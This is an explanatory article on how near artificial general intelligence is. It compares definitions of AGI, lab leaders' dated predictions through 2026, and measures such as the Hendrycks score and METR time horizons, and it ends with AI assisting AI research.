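# How near is artificial general intelligence? The claims, the doubts and the case against the question

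## What do people mean by AGI, and by a date for it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most mental work, unlike a program that only plays Go. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper for systems that rival the human brain and can do almost any task that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the phrase independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) give this history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* and add that people now often use the term as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable AI.

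That vagueness matters because much of the argument is about a date. Someone who predicts "AGI by 2030" hasn't said which event they mean or how sure they are that it will happen by then.

### Three camps

Lab leaders, the heads and founders of the companies that build the most capable models, mostly say AGI is a few years away, and some say it is here. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists "Welcome to the AGI era" when the company launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the Hindustan Times reported in *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Days before the launch, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

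Sceptics think AGI is further off than lab leaders say, or that present methods will not reach it. They point to what the models still lack and question how much a high test score proves. After the Astra launch, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, in Live Science, reported that independent researchers attributed the model's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence.

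Pragmatists think the date of AGI is the wrong thing to ask about. The title of *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) summarizes one version of the view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, recommends that governments ask how to prepare for a range of possible AI futures. It also reviews the forecasts at length, so a pragmatist can still care a lot about timing.

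### What would count as success

OpenAI's charter gives the best-known definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard splits this into breadth (many kinds of work) and autonomy (nobody directing each step). The definition measures systems against paid work, and Sarma and colleagues point out that it leaves open which tasks qualify and how much "most" is. If nursing and bricklaying count, for example, a system with no body could outperform every accountant and still not meet the definition.

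Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. A system with a lasting gap in any of them would not qualify, whatever its economic value. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, use much the same standard when they describe AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities that humans have".

Legg, their co-author, also has a more modest term, minimal AGI, for a system that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can typically do. Such a system must manage the things that nearly everybody can do, but it need not do original physics.

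Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning AI that is better than top experts in most fields and can work alone for long periods. This definition sets a far higher standard within a field than Legg's, but it allows the AI to be weak in some fields, which Legg's wording barely allows.

Aguilera Briones (2026) observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a definition such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Some definitions also differ in the kind of ability they measure. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, measures how efficiently a system picks up a new skill and gives no credit for skills it already has. Aguilera Briones concludes that the leading definitions measure different quantities and should not be treated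 as rival estimates of the same one.

In 2023 a Google DeepMind team that included Legg tried to avoid setting a single threshold for AGI. Their "Levels of AGI" framework rates a system on depth, meaning how well it performs compared with people, and on breadth, meaning the range of tasks on which it performs that well. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), "Competent" requires the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" means better than everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as Virtuoso but narrow. The general-purpose systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent. Aguilera Briones considers Competent the level that fits most earlier ideas of AGI.

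The framework does not consider how a system gets its results or require it to have a body. Its treatment of breadth is crude, though, because it classes every system as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this division and proposed five grades of generality.

Burnell and colleagues have since taken a different approach, dividing cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and steering one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what share of those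 adults the AI beats in each faculty. This produces a profile with no overall score. The profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems because there are still no good tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

### A score out of 100

A rival scheme does produce a single number. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, one of its best-known sceptics. The paper takes ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists made by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a system that reaches 100% is AGI.

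| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

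Each ability breaks down into smaller tests. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is worth 10 points: 4 for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation (inferring an unstated rule from simple feedback). GPT-5 scored 7, losing 2 points on induction and 1 on adaptation.

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points between the two models. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. The example questions for it are everyday requests to recall what is on a grocery list, name a person met yesterday, or use a format discussed that week.

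These numbers are now out of date. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, with no scores for the models that lab leaders and sceptics are currently arguing about. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

The main objection is that averaging ten equally weighted scores lets a strength in one area make up for a complete absence in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) calls this compensability and rescores the two models with less of it. It raises each of the ten scores to a power *p*, averages the results, and takes the *p*-th root. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the weakest scores pull the result down more. *p* = 0 stands for the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result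 zero. GPT-5's score, which Fourati gives as 58% at *p* = 1, drops to 50% at *p* = 0.5 and 16% at *p* = 0. Averaged over the range from *p* = 1 to *p* = −1, GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%.

I would not lean on the exact figures.

The true geometric mean of GPT-5's scores is zero, because it scored zero for memory storage. Fourati gets 16% only by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and a different tiny number would give a different result. The complaint about the ordinary average still holds. If a later model raised memory storage from 0 to 30% of full marks, that average would rise by only three points, however much more useful the model became.

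Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this in their paper. They write that the total "could be misleading", since a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten-part profile next to the total, and they call equal weights one choice among many. The objection applies to statements like "GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI", which treat every point as an equal amount of progress. It doesn't affect their definition of AGI as a score of 100%, because no system can reach that score with an ability missing.

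Tests for AGI also differ in whether they give a model credit for using aids. Many developers make up for a model's poor long-term memory by giving it a very large context window (the text it can work with at one time) or a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues regard both as workarounds that mask the weakness, while Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. A model with a good built-in search tool might therefore do well on memory under Burnell's scheme and badly under Hendrycks's.

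### What a date means

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some other stated milestone, will arrive. Headlines reduce it to a single year, but the forecast is a spread of probabilities across many years, usually with some chance that the milestone never arrives.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2035 and 80% by the end of 2060. Her median is 2035, the date by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. That need not be the most likely year, and she is not promising AGI by then. She can truthfully say that AGI could arrive by 2028, but not that it probably will, which would take a chance above 50%. "Could" is a very weak claim, since even a 2% chance would justify it and it would not be proved wrong if 2028 ended without AGI.

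Real forecasts follow the same pattern. Aguilera Briones cites a survey of AI researchers that put the chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. One journalist could honestly report that researchers think this could happen by 2027, and another that they think it is decades away.

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an event if something else happens. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2032 at 60% if spending on computing power keeps growing and at 20% if it stalls, and thinks growth is 70% likely. Her overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. Her median date is before 2032 if spending grows and after 2032 if it stalls, so a reader who misses the condition on the 60% will think she expects AGI sooner than she does. The condition "if AGI arrives at all" is also easy to overlook. Someone who gives AGI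 a 60% chance of ever arriving, with a median of 2045 if it does, gives it only a 30% chance of arriving by 2045.

Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts, because an official cannot tell from a bare 20% whether a given policy would change the odds. They also separate three events that people may mean when they give a date for AGI: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; products and workplaces adopt it; and it affects productivity, jobs or national security measurably. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the same gap will recur.

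### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a company finishes a new system in 2029. Given a written brief, it works alone for days and produces better results than the leading specialists in programming, mathematics, biology, law and finance. It has no body. It also remembers nothing from one job to the next, so a user who explains the office filing rules on Monday has to explain them again on Tuesday. In every other mental ability, it at least matches a well-educated adult.

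| Definition | Is it AGI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Depends | Yes if "most work" means desk work, doubtful if manual work counts |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Yes | It beats top experts in most fields and works alone |
| Levels of AGI | Probably, at Competent or above | The test is performance on most tasks, so one gap need not be fatal |
| Legg's minimal AGI | No | An ordinary person remembers Monday's instructions |
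| Hassabis's full range | No | Learning from experience is a human cognitive ability |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, 90% | It scores zero for long-term memory storage |

The system meets the definition that sounds hardest, beating top experts, but not the one that sounds easiest, so the definitions do not form a single scale of difficulty.

Suppose two people have read the same test results and accept them all. One uses Amodei's definition, is happy to call what it describes AGI, and expects it to arrive in 2029. The other uses Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, thinks lasting memory will take a new training method, and gives 2036 as the median date for gaining the missing ten points.

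## What do the heads of AI laboratories say?

Most of the best-known predictions by lab leaders are still open in early December 2026, though two expire at the end of the year. The table lists the predictions by deadline. Where a speaker gave a span such as "two to three years", the deadline is counted from the month of the remark.

| Speaker | Date of remark | Claim | Definition | Deadline | Stated confidence |
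|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | August 2026 | OpenAI will have an internal system he would call AGI | OpenAI's charter, with his own stress on inventing new things | End of 2026 | No figure |
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | August 2025 | "buildable end of 2026, running many copies 2027" | Amodei's powerful AI | End of 2026 to build it, 2027 for the copies | "pretty well on track" |
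| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | January 2026 | AI replaces the work of all software developers | One occupation, not AGI | January 2027 | No figure |
| Dario Amodei | January 2025 | AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | The phrase itself | January 2027 to January 2028 | No figure |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | January 2026 | AI smarter than any person | The phrase itself | End of 2027 at the latest | Possible by the end of 2026 |
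| Shane Legg, chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | The mental tasks an ordinary person can typically do | Before 2028 | 65% |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | "Nobel-level" research in several fields | Part of powerful AI | January 2028 | No figure |
| Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind | October 2026 | "It's soon": two to three years | The full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2028 to October 2029 | No figure |
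| Sam Altman | June 2026 | AI surpasses human intelligence | The phrase itself | 2030 | "I would certainly say" |

Legg is the only person in the table who gave a percentage. The others gave dates without odds, which makes a wrong prediction hard to judge, because someone who says "by the end of the year" may be certain of the event or may think it 55% likely.

### Altman's deadline

Altman said that OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI before the end of 2026, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). He made the claim in interviews for TIME, which the magazine published on 26 August in Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026). The claim concerns a system inside the company, so OpenAI could meet the deadline without releasing anything. Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research, estimated that the company was about 80% of the way to AGI. This was an internal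 estimate, as Infobae points out, since there is no agreed scale for measuring progress towards AGI.

The forecast rested on Astra, the family of models OpenAI was then developing. In a demonstration for TIME, 16 AI agents divided up a research-level mathematics problem, solved the parts and assembled a possible proof. In another, the system moved between computer programs faster than a human could, according to Altman. He cared most about whether a model could invent new things, an ability he considered especially close to what AGI means. He expected Astra to be OpenAI's first model to do so in a way that mattered.

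That differs considerably from the charter's "most economically valuable work". A model could prove new theorems and still be useless for running a payroll department. The claim also makes Altman the judge of whether it came true, so an outsider who thinks the system falls short can disagree but can't show that the prediction failed.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a week after the TIME article. The day before the launch, Altman told Axios (2026) about "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". On 1 December, at Amazon's cloud computing conference, re:Invent, he said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe and would help to discover new science. ETV Bharat's account of the talk, *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), includes no claim that OpenAI has met the year-end target, though the deadline has not yet passed.

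Altman's other remarks are hard to reconcile. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then a few days later called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" (techyes, *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*). He conceded that getting there would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". In June 2026 he expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). By late July he thought the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people, had arrived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). A month later he was promising AGI by the end of the year.

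Taken literally, the July remark means that AI has already passed human level, while the August remark means that it hasn't quite reached it. The two are consistent if Altman uses "singularity" to mean a process that has begun rather than a threshold that AI has crossed, as he may. But then we can't learn much from either remark about what a system can do on a given date.

### Anthropic, xAI and Meta

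Amodei has pointed to the end of 2026 or 2027 for what he calls powerful AI. Clark gave the same timeframe on 31 August 2025 when asked whether Anthropic's view had changed. He said a company could build such a system by the end of 2026 and would run many copies of it in 2027, but added that there were many reasons this might not happen. The number of copies matters because thousands of them would be closer to a workforce than to a research result.

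Amodei has also made narrower claims that are easier to check. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" scientific research in several fields within two. He also said half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. Kahn (2026) reports all three claims in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*.

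The deadline for the claim about developers is next month. Because the claim covers "all" of the work that programmers used to do themselves, models that could do nearly all of it would probably not be enough. The claim is about work, so it could hold even if companies kept their programmers to decide what the software should do.

A year earlier, also at Davos, Amodei had forecast AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal. That range ends in January 2028, the same month as the date for Nobel-level research. This suggests that his latest date did not change during 2025, although the two claims describe somewhat different abilities.

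In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow, but not pause, its releases of the most capable models. If companies do so, his dates could turn out too early even if he is right about what the technology could have done. He does not say in any of his predictions that they assume no such slowdown.

Musk, also at Davos in January 2026, said that AI might be smarter than any human being by the end of that year and would be by the end of 2027 at the latest. He didn't say what a system would have to do to count as smarter.

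Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has been vaguer. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best people in nearly every field, was in sight, but he named no year for its arrival. He added that the rest of the decade would probably determine its course. Meta has invested heavily in large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. Kahn reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, told the Davos audience that this was one reason he left Meta in November 2025.

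### How Hassabis and Legg revised their estimates

Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind when he spoke at Davos. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September he was its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In October he told the Wall Street Journal's magazine that AGI was two to three years away and that he was "updating nearer and nearer". Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists this estimate alongside his earlier ones, and the Free Press Journal and Kahn report others.

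| When he said it | Estimate | Dates implied | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | End of 2030 to end of 2035 | Tom's Guide |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years, with a 50% chance "within the decade" | Early 2031 to early 2036 | Kahn |
| Earlier in 2026, month not given | Three to five years | 2029 to 2031 | Free Press Journal |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | About 2030 | Tom's Guide |
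| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Free Press Journal |

Over ten months, he brought the earliest date in his range forward by about two years and the latest date by about six. Mainly, he no longer allows for a long wait. Headlines that say "by 2028" use the earliest date in the new range.

Outlets disagree about how Hassabis's estimate changed in between. The October reports give three to five years as his previous estimate, but the Free Press Journal calls the exact trajectory disputed and notes that others cite different figures, including longer windows at Davos and at the India AI Impact Summit in February. The figures may be compatible. "Around 2030", said in May 2026, is about four years away, which is within the three-to-five-year range. Hassabis could have kept to a longer window through February and shortened it in the spring, with reporters choosing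 different remarks as the starting point.

The January figures are hard to reconcile even with each other. If "within the decade" meant by 2030, he gave a 50% chance that AGI would arrive before his five-to-ten-year range began. If it meant within ten years, he left a 50% chance that AGI would arrive after the range ended. Either way, "five to ten years" was a rough guess.

It is only partly clear why Hassabis changed his mind. Tom's Guide attributes some of his confidence to progress with AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Hassabis has called today's agents a practice run for AGI. He has also acknowledged that he chose some of his more urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology seriously. That is a reason to discount the tone of his remarks, but it doesn't show that he adjusts his predicted dates for the same purpose.

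His list of what is missing changed much less than his estimate, at least through the spring. In January he named learning from a few examples, continual learning (gaining lasting knowledge from experience after training), long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. In April he still named continual learning, memory and reasoning, along with the models' inconsistency. He seems to have shortened his estimate because he expects researchers to fill these gaps sooner, not because he thinks they have already filled them. In September the DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that he directs with Legg and James Manyika of Google, took the same position in its launch essay. According to Constantin, the essay concedes that today's systems fail at some basic tasks and adds, "we expect those gaps to be closed soon."

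He has kept a high standard for AGI. At Davos he said that it must have all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all", including those of the greatest scientists and artists. He has since proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. Nearly every living physicist would fail that test. It makes sense only if AGI has to match what the best human minds have done, so his dates shouldn't be compared directly with Legg's.

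For years, Legg put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%. On 25 November 2026 he gave a 65% chance that minimal AGI, a system that can manage the ordinary person's range of mental tasks, would arrive before 2028, then 13 months away. The rise may be larger than the apparent 15 points, because "by 2028" in his earlier estimate could include 2028 itself.

### September 2026: the "AGI era"

The first declaration of the season came on 26 August, the day the TIME interviews appeared, when Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia told investors on an earnings call that AGI had been achieved "for many tasks". The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), reports that he was answering a question about OpenAI's pursuit of AGI. Huang saw little point in arguing about AGI because the industry had not agreed on what intelligence is or how to measure it.

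He could point to a reported score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a system must work out without instructions. Nvidia reported the score after putting its own software around Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic. Hours after the announcement, François Chollet, who created the test, objected that Nvidia had used the public demonstration games, and that a perfect score on those was not a perfect score on the benchmark.

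The qualification "for many tasks" is odd in a claim about general intelligence. Chess programs beat every human player at one task decades ago, and adding more tasks doesn't by itself give a system the breadth that every definition of AGI requires.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the briefing that AGI remained a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether Astra might mark the arrival of AGI, he replied, "I think it might be about this model." He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He ended the briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era."

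He stopped short of a formal declaration. When a reporter asked for one, he replied that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term, and thought OpenAI was flippant to use it that way after years of building it up.

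Brockman had been just as loose about the term in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that people have their own definitions of AGI and that it is "almost this blurry thing". OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everybody would recognise as AGI, he said, but it didn't turn out that way.

In OpenAI's demonstrations, Astra formatted a legal contract, built a 3D game, laid out a circuit board and drafted a tax return from a wage statement. It also helped to improve a mathematical result about the gaps between prime numbers. These tasks are varied and impressive, but OpenAI chose them, so they can't show that Astra meets the charter's definition. Axios wrote that it was not yet clear how well Astra would handle such tasks in the real world without critical errors.

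By 8 September, a few days later, Huang had dropped the words "for many tasks" and declared that "AGI has arrived", as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, with another 400,000 on the way. Two weeks earlier Huang had said that nobody agreed on how to measure intelligence, and he hadn't offered a measure since.

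Brockman shared Huang's post and thanked OpenAI's partners. He wrote that the world was moving into the AGI era, "whether you view it as this model, the last one ...". His wording leaves open whether AGI arrived before Astra, arrived with Astra or has yet to arrive.

The sceptic Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. According to Business Today, he called the announcement an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He then offered his own ten-point definition and said Astra met only one or two of the points. Someone can reject Marcus's list and still accept his first objection, because nobody can check a claim that AGI has arrived until the speaker says what would count as AGI.

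ARC Prize, which runs Chollet's tests, scored Astra for the launch and also declined to call it AGI. Legg told the Financial Times in mid-September that declaring AGI was premature.

### Where the leaders disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different definitions of AGI. Legg gives a 65% chance that minimal AGI, a system that can do what an ordinary person does, will arrive before 2028. Hassabis expects full AGI, a system that can match Einstein, in late 2028 or 2029. The two forecasts are compatible, since full AGI would follow minimal AGI by a year or two.

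Legg and Brockman are harder to reconcile, since Legg says it is too early to declare AGI and Brockman believes his company has reached it. Brockman could be right by the charter's standard and Legg by his own, because a system might outperform people at most paid work but be unable to do something that nearly everyone can. But Brockman didn't rely on the charter at the briefing. Until he names a standard, it is unclear whether the two men disagree about Astra or only about the definition of AGI.

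In January, Amodei and Hassabis disagreed about what AI would soon be able to do. Amodei expected it to do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years. Hassabis, who appeared with him at Davos, said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI and that coming up with important new conjectures was "much harder" than proving existing ones. Nobel-level research usually needs that kind of originality, so their definitions of AGI can't explain the whole difference. The gap between their forecasts has since narrowed. Amodei's date for such research is January 2028, and the early end of Hassabis's range for full AGI is now only nine months later.

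They also differ on how much remains to be invented. In the spring of 2026 Brockman said that OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models can go, and that "it is going to go to AGI" (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). Hassabis thought in January that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs and would not come from models built exactly like today's. Altman's "medium-sized breakthroughs" put him somewhere between them, and make him less confident than Brockman, his own company's president. More computing power and steady engineering should be enough if Brockman is right, whereas on Hassabis's view the date depends partly on discoveries whose timing can't be planned.

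Brockman and Hassabis differ over what counts as learning. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a model stores what it learns in its internal settings or in notes that it writes to itself and reads later. He cares whether the system can learn from its user and adapt, and he said that note-taking had gone "unreasonably far". A model that would otherwise forget Monday's filing rules can look them up in its notes on Tuesday, and Brockman would count that as learning. Hassabis still lists continual learning among the unsolved problems, because a model that consults its notes has not become any better at filing.

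## What is the case for AGI within a few years?

Lab leaders disagree about how much remains to be invented, but the case for AGI within a few years usually takes the same five steps:

1. Models have become more capable as developers have added computing power and training.
2. Tests can measure the rise.
3. The rise has not levelled off.
4. AI now helps to build AI, which should keep the rise going or make it steeper.
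5. A few more years of this should therefore be enough.

The evidence for the first step is the oldest. Language models predict text with fewer errors as developers add computing power, data and size, and the errors fall along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Sarma and colleagues consider scaling laws useful for forecasting, along with trends in computing power and investment. More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a right answer. This has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

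A scaling law predicts how well a model will guess the next word, but not when it could run an office. Forecasting a date for AGI therefore requires a measure of useful work that rises steadily enough to extrapolate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

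METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks. The original set ran from one second to 16 hours of human work, all of it in software or research, as METR acknowledged in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Each model then attempts each task about eight times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the last stage, in which METR fits a logistic curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is:

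chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's 50% horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is one half, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives both figures for each model. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon about 3.1 hours. A curve through 16 and 3.1 hours has a b of about 0.85. That curve implies that the model would complete 91% of one-hour tasks and 24% of 64-hour tasks, and that its 99% horizon would be about four minutes. The 99% figure is a long extrapolation, but it shows how much the horizon depends on the reliability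 an employer needs.

The hours measure how long a person takes, and the model may take far less time. A model with a 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks may pass some of them every time and fail others every time, rather than having an even chance on each.

### Seven doublings to a work year

A model with a 16-hour horizon is about seven doublings from a horizon of one work year, or 2,000 hours (50 forty-hour weeks). Seven doublings would take 49 months at the older pace of seven months each, or 28 months at four months each, which is closer to the pace since 2024.

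The last row of the table uses a more recent starting point, the release of GPT-6 Astra. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The row treats this as a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview at 50%: 16 hours, March 2026 | 7.0 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
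| Mythos Preview at 80%: 3.1 hours, March 2026 | 9.3 | April 2029 | August 2031 |
| GPT-6 Astra: about 40 hours, September 2026 | 5.6 | August 2028 | January 2030 |

The dates depend more on the doubling time than on the starting value. If the true horizon of Mythos Preview was only 8 hours, the wait grows by one doubling time, but a doubling time of seven months instead of four adds 21 months.

The starting values are uncertain, however. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had when it tested Mythos Preview, so the calculation starts at the edge of what the test could measure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR often has to guess how long a person would need for them. She puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence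 interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than 14 months at the faster pace.

The calculation also assumes that the pace holds for seven more doublings and that a year-long project differs from a day-long one only in length. The second assumption is doubtful, because someone who spends a year on a project has to notice when the early plan was wrong, and learns things that weren't in the brief. The resulting date is for software and research projects, and it applies to AGI only if AI can also do the rest of mental work by then.

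### Has the rise levelled off?

It had not by late November 2026. On the 20th, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal gives the latest doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

Forecasts are a useful check, because a trend is easy to see afterwards. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a 50% horizon of 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be no more than about 40 hours. By March she called this much too conservative. Astra's horizon of a work week, if the figure is right, is at the top of her range a month before the end of the year.

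A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, supports the same conclusion. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, so new models can be compared with old ones that were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch has put GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that in April 2026 the group found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four capability metrics, and attributed the speedup to reasoning models.

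The index has no natural unit, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond roughly to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, which by this rule is equivalent to a doubling every 4.3 months. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. That would be a doubling every 3.7 months.

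The agreement is less impressive than it looks because both measures rely on tasks with scorable answers, and the conversion comes from models that METR had already tested. The measures confirm that scores on such tasks are still rising fast.

### AI that helps to build AI

If AI speeds up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, extending the old trend gives dates for AGI that are too late. Each company's first evidence of such a speedup came from its own records.

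OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning at the same time and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

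Anthropic's comparable measure, the R&D Automation Index, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

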